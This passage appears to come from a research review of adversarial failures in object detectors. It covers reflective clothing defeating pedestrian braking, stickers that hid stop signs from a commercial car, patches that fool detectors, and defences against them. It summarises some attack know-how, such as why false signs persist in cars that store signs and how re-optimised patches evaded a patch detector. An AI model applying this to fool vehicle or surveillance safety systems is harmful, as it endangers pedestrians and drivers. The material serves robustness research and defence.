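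It is harder to say which part of the car failed. The bright strips may have overexposed the image. Or the camera may have recorded them well but the detector scored the person too low, perhaps because its training images included few dark bodies crossed by bright bands. Or the detector may have found the person and a later step rejected the detection. Kidd and Spivey suggest that either the hardware is inadequate or the algorithms cope badly with variations in how pedestrians look at night.

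Outsiders could narrow this down without inspecting the software. Matt white strips in the same places would produce a similar pattern without the glare. If the car braked for those, the brightness of the reflection would be the likely cause of the earlier failure to brake. Images from the car's camera would show whether the reflective strips had washed out the rest of the body.

The effect of a pattern also depends on how the car combines its sensors. *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but not in the dark* describes an earlier IIHS test of eight small SUVs, whose systems used one camera, two cameras, a camera and radar, or radar alone. If a camera missed 10% of pedestrians and a radar independently missed 5%, both would miss 0.5% of pedestrians.

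| Rule for braking | Pedestrians missed, ordinary clothes | Pedestrians missed, clothes that always defeat the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Either sensor is enough | 0.5% | 5% |
| Both sensors must agree | 14.5% | 100% |

Requiring sensors to agree prevents the car from braking for false detections, such as a figure projected onto the road, but it also lets a pattern visible only to the camera disable the whole system. Nobody outside the companies can tell from a collision which rule a car uses.

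IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports that pedestrian braking systems reduce pedestrian crashes by 27% on average. Kidd and Spivey note that earlier research had found this benefit during the day but not at night. The Forester's result shows that 2023 technology could perform well in the dark. But the test included only three cars, so it can't show how common the problem with reflective strips is.

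### Traffic signs and a car that remembers them

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested sign recognition in four popular cars from the 2023 or 2024 model years. They drove the cars at 5 mph towards a stop sign or a 25 mph speed-limit sign on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons. Some cars recognised only one of the two signs, which left five pairings of car and sign to test.

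The cars correctly displayed the untreated signs in all 15 runs, three for each pairing of sign and car. The team then covered parts of the signs with stickers made with three published attack methods, each in two versions. Of the 30 combinations of sticker, sign and car, 28 had no effect in any of their three runs. The other two, both involving the same car, hid the stop sign in all three runs.

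Part of the explanation may be that three of the four cars stored a sign's position until they had passed it, whereas an ordinary tracker typically drops an object within 3 seconds. The team showed a sign to a stationary car for one second, hid it for up to 60 seconds, then drove past the spot. The three cars still behaved as if the sign were there.

With such a memory, a missed sign and a false sign are no longer equally likely to affect the driver. If the approach is divided into *m* segments, each just long enough for the car to store a sign, then *m* = *d*/(*vt*), where *d* is the distance at which a sign becomes detectable, *v* is the car's speed and *t* is the time needed to store a sign. A sign detectable from 30 metres, a speed of 13 metres per second and a storage time of half a second give between 4 and 5 segments. A pattern has to work in every segment to hide a real sign, so Wang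 and colleagues multiply the segments' success rates to get *f*₁ × *f*₂ × … × *f*ₘ. Creating a false sign takes only one success, and the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *f*₁)(1 − *f*₂)…(1 − *f*ₘ).

| Failure rate in each of 5 segments | Real sign missed on the whole approach | False sign stored at least once |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 41% |
| 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 90% | 59% | over 99.9% |

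By this estimate, a shop logo that the detector occasionally mistakes for a sign is a bigger problem for these cars than a scratch that occasionally makes it miss a real one.

The multiplication assumes that the segments are independent, but a fixed mark on a sign makes them correlated. If the mark works in either all five segments of a drive or none, the chances in both columns equal the rate in the first. The real chances should lie between these extremes, because the sign grows in the image as the car approaches. One optimised sticker hid a stop sign from an older detector in every frame at 25 to 30 metres, but in only 10% of frames at 5 to 10 metres. Its average success rate over all distances was 56.8%, but its estimated chance of hiding the sign from a car with a memory was 6.6%.

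### Ordinary stickers, dirt and shadows

The commercial test compared optimised stickers only with untreated signs, so it doesn't directly measure the effect of an ordinary sticker or graffiti. But an optimised sticker covers part of the sign just as an ordinary one does. The 28 ineffective combinations never hid a sign in 84 runs, so most ordinary stickers of similar size and position probably wouldn't hide one from these cars either, at least in bright sun and at very low speed. Two combinations did hide the stop sign. Testing a plain sticker of the same shape would show whether covering those parts of the sign was enough to hide it.

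The low speed gives the detector more time to recognise a sign. The car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres at 5 mph, compared with less than 4 seconds at 30 mph. A dirty sign that the detector recognises only occasionally might therefore be stored at 5 mph but missed at 30 mph.

Natural marks also differ in how long they last and how many cars they affect. A tree's shadow may cover a sign for an hour each afternoon. Graffiti stays until someone removes it, so every car with the same software may miss that sign. Dirt on a camera lens affects all signs, but only for one car. A useful test would be to drive past a clean sign and the same sign with a given mark, many times and at normal speed, and count missed signs per drive rather than per frame.

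## What these failures show about detectors

Researchers have used failures like these to argue for general claims about how detectors work. Three common claims are that optimised patches exploit something specific rather than a general weakness to busy patterns, that detectors rely more on texture and surroundings than on shape, and that more accurate detectors are also more robust. The experiments behind them do not fully support any of the three.

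### Optimised patches and busy patterns

The argument that optimised patches are a special case runs as follows:

- An optimised patch causes far more missed detections than a control patch of the same size in the same place.
- The control patches are representative of busy patterns in general.
- So the optimised patch doesn't work just by being busy. It works because the optimisation found something specific to the detector.

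Optimised patches reduce the detection of people in visible-light images much more than control patches do. The difference is smaller for many other objects, where a grey panel alone causes most of the loss. It is harder to defend the claim that the controls represent ordinary patterns, because most studies use only one or two, and the usual one is a plain grey panel rather than a busy texture. If one busy texture in ten hid people as well as an optimised patch does, a study that tested five randomly chosen busy textures would have a 59% chance of including none of them.

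Moving the patch away from the object rules out occlusion as the cause. When Saha and colleagues put patches in the corner of the image, the control patches had almost no effect, while optimised patches lowered YOLOv2's mAP by about 20 points. Blurring the attacked images raised mAP from 56.24 to 71.53, so the patches worked largely through their fine detail. Random noise also has fine detail but did no harm, so the arrangement of that detail must have mattered. When the team included the blur in the optimisation, the new patches lowered mAP to 53.25, so the detector evidently had more than one weakness of this kind.

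Zheng and colleagues come closer to testing busyness itself. They compared optimised patches that look abstract with optimised patches that look like ordinary pictures, and found little difference in the amount of fine detail. Yet person AP was between 34 and 44 with three abstract kinds of patch and between 71 and 73 with two natural-looking kinds. If busyness did the damage, the two groups should have been about equally harmful. (Keeping a patch natural-looking also restricts the search, so these patches may simply be less thoroughly optimised.)

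The evidence therefore supports the claim that a typical busy pattern harms detectors much less than an optimised one does. An ordinary pattern might still exploit the same weaknesses. Researchers have tested too few fabrics and posters to find a rare one that works as well as an optimised patch, and the randomly placed cold squares show that a non-optimised pattern can sometimes do considerable harm.

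### Shuffling the pieces of an object

The two observations usually used to argue that detectors rely less on shape than on texture or surroundings don't prove it. The first is that a detector's output often stays the same when an object's shape changes but its texture does not. The second is that the output often changes when only the surroundings do. Even if both are true, a detector could depend heavily on all three.

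Lau and colleagues tested how much EfficientDet-D7 relies on shape. Inside each predicted box, they swapped a random piece of the image with another piece three times, which they judged left the object barely recognisable by its shape. They then found the new box that best overlapped the original and recorded the change in the object's probability. Over ten repetitions, the average change was modest, both on COCO and on their own collection of mislabelled photographs. In one example, the detector still labelled a shark "airplane" after its pieces were shuffled.

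This is weaker evidence for texture than it seems. Three swaps move at most six pieces, so much of the outline may survive. A moved piece also keeps any part of the object it contains, such as a fin or a wheel, and that part has shape as well as texture. Lau and colleagues attribute the result to both texture and small parts of the object. The more thorough shuffling by Burgert and colleagues severely impaired a traditionally trained classifier's performance.

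Rotation gives stronger evidence for the opposite view. In *ContextShift*, Zlotnikov, Lazarovich and Ben-Shahar (2026) tested five detectors on altered COCO photographs: Faster R-CNN, Deformable DETR, YOLO26, RF-DETR and D-FINE, another recent transformer. In one test, they cut out an object, rotated it, put it back in the same place and filled any gap with background. Averaged over the detectors and several angles, AP for the rotated objects fell to 57% of its original value, and missed detections rose by 94%. When they moved an object elsewhere in its scene without rotating it, AP was still 94% of its original value.

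A rotated object keeps its colours, surface and surroundings, so a detector that relied mainly on these should have detected it reliably. Rotation also turns stripes and other directional textures, so it doesn't isolate shape perfectly, but the result is hard to explain if shape plays only a minor part.

### Replacing the background

Lau and colleagues also tested whether the background affects the label. Using Mask R-CNN, they kept only the object detected with the highest confidence in each image and replaced everything else with one of six backgrounds: underwater, beach, forest, road, mountain or sky. The detector found nothing in these backgrounds with a probability above 0.1. Replacing the background had little effect on the object's probability.

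They then used *integrated gradients*, a method that divides a score among the pixels that contributed to it. The method adds up the score's sensitivity to each pixel as a blank image gradually changes into the real one. On 1,000 random images, EfficientDet-D4's scores for most classes came mainly from pixels inside the box, though pixels outside it could still have contributed a sizeable share. When the model mislabelled a ceiling fan as "airplane", the score came mainly from the blades, while the lights in the middle and the surrounding room contributed little.

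Zlotnikov and colleagues reached almost the opposite conclusion. They took objects from photographs that each contained a single object from one of 30 classes, and blended them into pictures of other places in which a detector had found no objects. They counted detections at a confidence threshold of 0.25.

| Detector | Share of AP kept | Change in missed detections | Change in false detections |
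|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO26 | 93% | +159% | −48% |
| Faster R-CNN | 89% | +227% | −42% |
| D-FINE | 87% | +152% | −33% |
| Deformable DETR | 81% | +90% | −61% |
| RF-DETR | 78% | +184% | −53% |

The percentages for missed and false detections are relative. A detector that originally missed 5 of 100 objects would miss about 16 after a 227% rise.

Lau and colleagues tested whether a new background changed the class probability of the most confidently detected object in each image, while Zlotnikov and colleagues tested whether the detector still reported each object. A new background could leave the label of an easy object unchanged and still make the detector miss a harder one. The fall in false detections fits this explanation, since it suggests that most of the missing detections disappeared rather than changed class. Similarly, none of the MetaOD failures that Wang and Su checked by hand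 were changes of class.

Differences between the models probably don't explain the conflict, because Mask R-CNN is closely related to Faster R-CNN, which had the largest relative rise in missed detections. Rosenfeld and colleagues saw labels change when they added distant objects, so some of the conflict remains. Zlotnikov and colleagues also found that the detectors seemed to produce fewer usable candidate boxes for the missed objects, most of which did not have scores just below the threshold. If backgrounds barely mattered, we would expect most losses to be near the threshold. Repeating Lau's test on every object, and counting those left without a box, would show whether the two results agree.

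### Missing and misleading surroundings

The same study also placed objects on artificial backgrounds. These results are averages over the five detectors:

| Background | Share of AP kept | Change in missed detections |
|---|---|---|
| One solid colour | 95% | +13% |
| Smooth gradient | 91% | +20% |
| Smooth random noise | 82% | +32% |

All three backgrounds remove the original scene, so the loss of helpful surroundings can't explain the difference between them. The team cut out the objects in every case, so the cutting alone can't explain it either. The noise, a non-optimised pattern, made detectors miss objects it didn't cover. This fits Rosenfeld's suggestion that background features interfere with those of the object. The noise may also have made some outlines harder to see.

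For these detectors, misleading surroundings seem to be worse than missing ones. The solid colour provides no familiar surroundings, so it should have been very harmful if detectors mainly needed them.

To measure how well an object suits a scene, Zlotnikov and colleagues used *normalised pointwise mutual information* (NPMI). If *p*(*o*) is the share of images with an object *o*, *p*(*s*) the share showing a scene *s*, and *p*(*o*, *s*) the share with both, then

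NPMI = log[*p*(*o*, *s*) / (*p*(*o*) *p*(*s*))] / −log *p*(*o*, *s*)

The value is 0 if object and scene occur together as often as chance predicts, and its maximum is 1. If boats and harbours each appear in 2% of images, and appear together in 1%, the ratio inside the first logarithm is 25 and the NPMI is about 0.70.

Detection was best at intermediate NPMI values and worse at both ends, although one would expect it to improve steadily as NPMI rises. The team suggests that a very typical scene requires specific details that the pasted object lacks. Unedited photographs showed a similar pattern, so pasting can't be the whole cause. But real objects in different scenes also differ in size and visibility, so this check can't isolate the effect of the scene.

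Whether detectors should use an object's surroundings depends partly on the task. Lau and colleagues think detectors use them too little, because a detector that took the water into account could have given the shark a lower score for "airplane". Saha and colleagues note that context improves accuracy but also lets a patch in the corner of an image hide objects elsewhere in it. A detector that treats water as strong evidence against aeroplanes will also tend to miss the wreck of a real one on the seabed. That would be a serious failure for a search team, but someone sorting holiday photographs might accept it in return for fewer false detections.

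### Does accuracy bring robustness?

A detector that scores well on a standard test may still fail on unusual images, because it can score well by learning regularities that hold only in that test's photographs. The argument for expecting accurate detectors to be robust assumes that they score well because they have learned what objects look like, which should also help on unusual images.

*COCO-O* (2023) presents a test set of COCO's classes in six unusual settings or styles, including cartoons, sketches and tattoos. It compares more than 100 detectors. Classic detectors with a higher mAP on COCO tended to have a higher mAP on the unusual images too. The paper fits a straight line to this trend and calls a detector's distance above the line its *effective robustness*. If the line predicts a score of 20 on the unusual images and a detector scores 26, its effective robustness is 6.

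More accurate detectors tend to score higher on unusual images, but a higher score doesn't imply a smaller loss. When the background changed, the highly accurate RF-DETR kept the smallest share of its AP, while the much older Faster R-CNN kept a larger share. Faster R-CNN isn't necessarily the better choice, because a detector that loses a larger share can still end with a higher score. For example, with invented starting scores, a detector that starts at 75 and keeps 78% ends at 58.5, while one that starts at 58 and keeps 89% ends at 51.6.

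Other recent comparisons are mixed. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) reports that mAP on tattoos was about 76% lower than on COCO for Faster R-CNN and 69% lower for RT-DETR, a newer transformer. RT-DETR's estimated uncertainty rose only marginally, so a user would have had little warning of the drop. *SULAND v2* (2026), a study of landmine detection from drones and ground robots, found that every detector lost accuracy under unfamiliar conditions, where larger versions of a model were not consistently more accurate than smaller ones.

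The correlation between the seven detectors' scores on COCO and on Natural Adversarial Objects is only 0.28. It rises to 0.61 if boxes on unknown objects don't count as errors. Accuracy on COCO may therefore be a better guide to errors on known classes than to false detections on unknown objects such as sharks and coins. But seven detectors are very few, and one of them was used to help choose the photographs.

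These tests also don't cover every change that a user might meet. In *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity*, Chakraborty et al. (2026) point out that they often stay within one family of datasets, while users may apply a detector to images collected in a completely different way. The tests don't isolate posters and other added patterns either. The old grey-panel tests measure the effect of such patterns more directly. YOLOv3 and a version of Faster R-CNN were about equally good at detecting people, but the panel lowered Faster R-CNN's AP by twice as much. Similar accuracy on ordinary photographs therefore doesn't guarantee similar robustness to a blank panel.

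### Training on the images that caused failures

Remedies can help show whether different failures have a common cause. If two kinds of failure share a cause, a remedy for one should reduce the other. A remedy that doesn't carry over is weaker evidence of separate causes, because the detector may only have adapted to the exact patterns it was trained on.

Wang and Su trained the detector SSD MobileNet on 900 driving photographs, then used MetaOD to generate 18,707 images in which an added object made the detector fail. They trained it further in three ways and tested each version on 100 ordinary driving photographs.

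| Images in the further training | Average mAP |
|---|---|
| The original 900 | 9.3 |
| The original 900 and 900 that had caused failures | 10.5 |
| The original 900 and 900 with added objects, whether or not they caused failures | 8.6 |

Images that had exposed errors were more useful than images with added objects in general. But the test photographs contained no added objects, so the gain doesn't show that the non-local effects became rarer. The scores are also low, and a difference of about one point on 100 images could easily be due to chance.

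The labelling may have distorted the result too. The team reused the labels of the original photographs, so the added objects apparently had no labels. Training would then have penalised the detector for correctly finding an added car. This could explain the drop to 8.6, though the failure-causing images had the same problem and training on them still helped.

### Training with pasted objects

Saha and colleagues tested whether pasting ordinary objects into training images protects a detector against optimised patches in the corner of an image. They took the objects from other photographs and blurred the edges. For comparison, they trained other versions of YOLOv2 either on optimised patches or with a penalty on any influence from outside an object's box.

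| Training | mAP, no patch | mAP, optimised patch in the corner | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.85 | 56.24 | 20.6 |
| Optimised patches, 30 steps of optimisation | 70.47 | 50.47 | 20.0 |
| Optimised patches, 2,000 steps | 64.01 | 41.55 | 22.5 |
| Pasted objects | 65.67 | 60.35 | 5.3 |
| Penalty on outside influence | 76.09 | 64.84 | 11.3 |

Training with non-optimised pasted objects reduced the loss to about a quarter, whereas training on optimised patches barely changed it. This is good evidence that the optimised patches worked partly through a general reliance on surroundings. However, training with pasted objects also lowered mAP without a patch by 11 points. The penalty lowered it by less than one point and gave the highest score with a patch, so YOLOv2 evidently didn't need all of the outside influence to do well on ordinary photographs.

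Zlotnikov and colleagues report no such drawback for their version of the remedy. They trained detectors on images with altered objects and backgrounds, and every version did better than standard training, both on original photographs and on altered ones. The two studies used different detectors and methods, so it is unclear why their results differ.

### Teaching a detector to recognise patches

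Strack, Waseda and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks on Infrared Human Detection*, tested whether training a detector on ordinary occlusion also protects it against optimised patches. They added random squares to the training images of an infrared YOLOv5. The squares were black, filled with noise, or made by inverting the brightness of part of the image. In some versions, they also labelled the squares, so the detector learned "patch" as a class alongside "person".

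| Patches in training | Person AP, no patch | Noise patch | Optimised patch | Simulated warm and cold pastes, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.92 | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| Ordinary, unlabelled | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.51 | 0.66 |
| Ordinary, labelled | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| Optimised, unlabelled | 0.93 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Optimised, labelled | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.74 |

When the detector had standard training, the noise patch caused 39% as much loss as the optimised patch. When it was trained with labelled ordinary patches, the figure rose to 88%. The detector had lost most of its particular weakness to the optimised pattern, even though its training included no optimised patches. This is evidence against a strict separation between optimised patches and ordinary ones.

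Training with occlusion alone was not enough. AP with the optimised patch was only 0.41 when the labelled training squares were all black, compared with 0.78 when they were all brightness-inverted, so the detector seems to have needed training with textured covers.

The result is limited because the test set contained only 84 images with 154 people, and infrared images have less texture than ordinary photographs. The comparison is also fully fair only if the team recomputed the optimised patches for each retrained detector, as an attacker would, and the paper is unclear about whether they did.

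### Adversarial training

In *adversarial training*, the detector learns to cope with harmful patterns computed during training. *PBCAT* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) combined small optimised patches with a faint optimised change to the whole image, of at most 4 of the 255 brightness steps per pixel value. They tested Faster R-CNN on people with optimised patches and on computer-generated people in two kinds of optimised clothing. They recomputed the patterns for each defence.

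| Training of Faster R-CNN | Optimised patch | Optimised texture | Optimised camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Patches only | 35.4 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Faint whole-image changes only | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| Full method | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

(The values are AP50 for people. The paper's test of the method's separate parts gives 63.3 instead of 60.2.)

Training on patches didn't help against either patches or clothing, so that row of the table doesn't establish that the two exploit different weaknesses. A remedy that worked against patches might still protect against clothing. The row for faint changes shows that training on changes far subtler than a poster or a shirt can make a detector more robust to both patches and clothing.

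This didn't hold for every detector. Training DN-DETR, a transformer, on faint changes raised its AP50 with an optimised patch from 2.4 to 23.5 but left its AP50 near zero with both kinds of clothing. The full method raised AP50 to 16.8 for the texture and 56.8 for the camouflage. Shared weaknesses therefore seem to depend on the detector's design as well as on the patterns.

The full method lowered AP50 slightly on unaltered pedestrian photographs, from 96.2 to 95.4, and raised it from 86.4 to 92.5 on computer-generated people without adversarial clothing. The comparisons include no random camouflage, grey panel or ordinary poster, so they don't show whether adversarial training helps against non-optimised patterns. In the classifier tests by Ford and colleagues, similar training didn't help against every ordinary change.

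### Removing patches before detection

Some defences look for patches and remove them, often without changing the detector. They have to distinguish a patch from an ordinary patterned object. LGS, for example, smooths areas where neighbouring pixels differ sharply, but checked shirts and hedges have such areas too.

Such defences often lower average accuracy on unaltered photographs only slightly. In tests by Li and colleagues, Faster R-CNN's AP50 on the pedestrian photographs stayed at 96.2 with a defence called SAC and fell to 95.9 with LGS and 92.3 with Jedi. On computer-generated people, another defence, PatchZero, lowered AP50 from 86.4 to 79.4. These averages are weak evidence about striking patterns, which may be rare in the test images.

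Zheng and colleagues found more direct signs that defences can harm detection. PAD was one of the most effective of their 11 defences in digital tests, but it often marked background as part of a patch. In tests with printed patches, it also tended to mistake people for patches, which caused detection errors. Another defence, DIFFender, lowered person AP from 73.48 to 67.51 on images containing one kind of natural-looking optimised patch.

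Training some of these defences on a wider range of patches helped, but unevenly. On a kind of patch missing from the new training images, it raised AP from 4.17 to 71.29 with SAC but only from 18.29 to 22.36 with Ad-YOLO. Attackers can also adapt to a defence. Saha and colleagues trained a network to spot their corner patches, and it was right 98% of the time. When they optimised new patches against both this network and the detector, the network's accuracy fell below 6%, and the new patches were almost as harmful as the originals.

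A defence that recognises only strange-looking patches will miss natural-looking ones, but one that covers a broader range of patterns may remove harmless prints. Zheng and colleagues found that blacking out the area a defence marks as a patch generally works well against optimised patches. An ordinary camouflage shirt hides hardly anyone from a detector, but blacking it out could affect detection as if something were blocking the wearer's torso.
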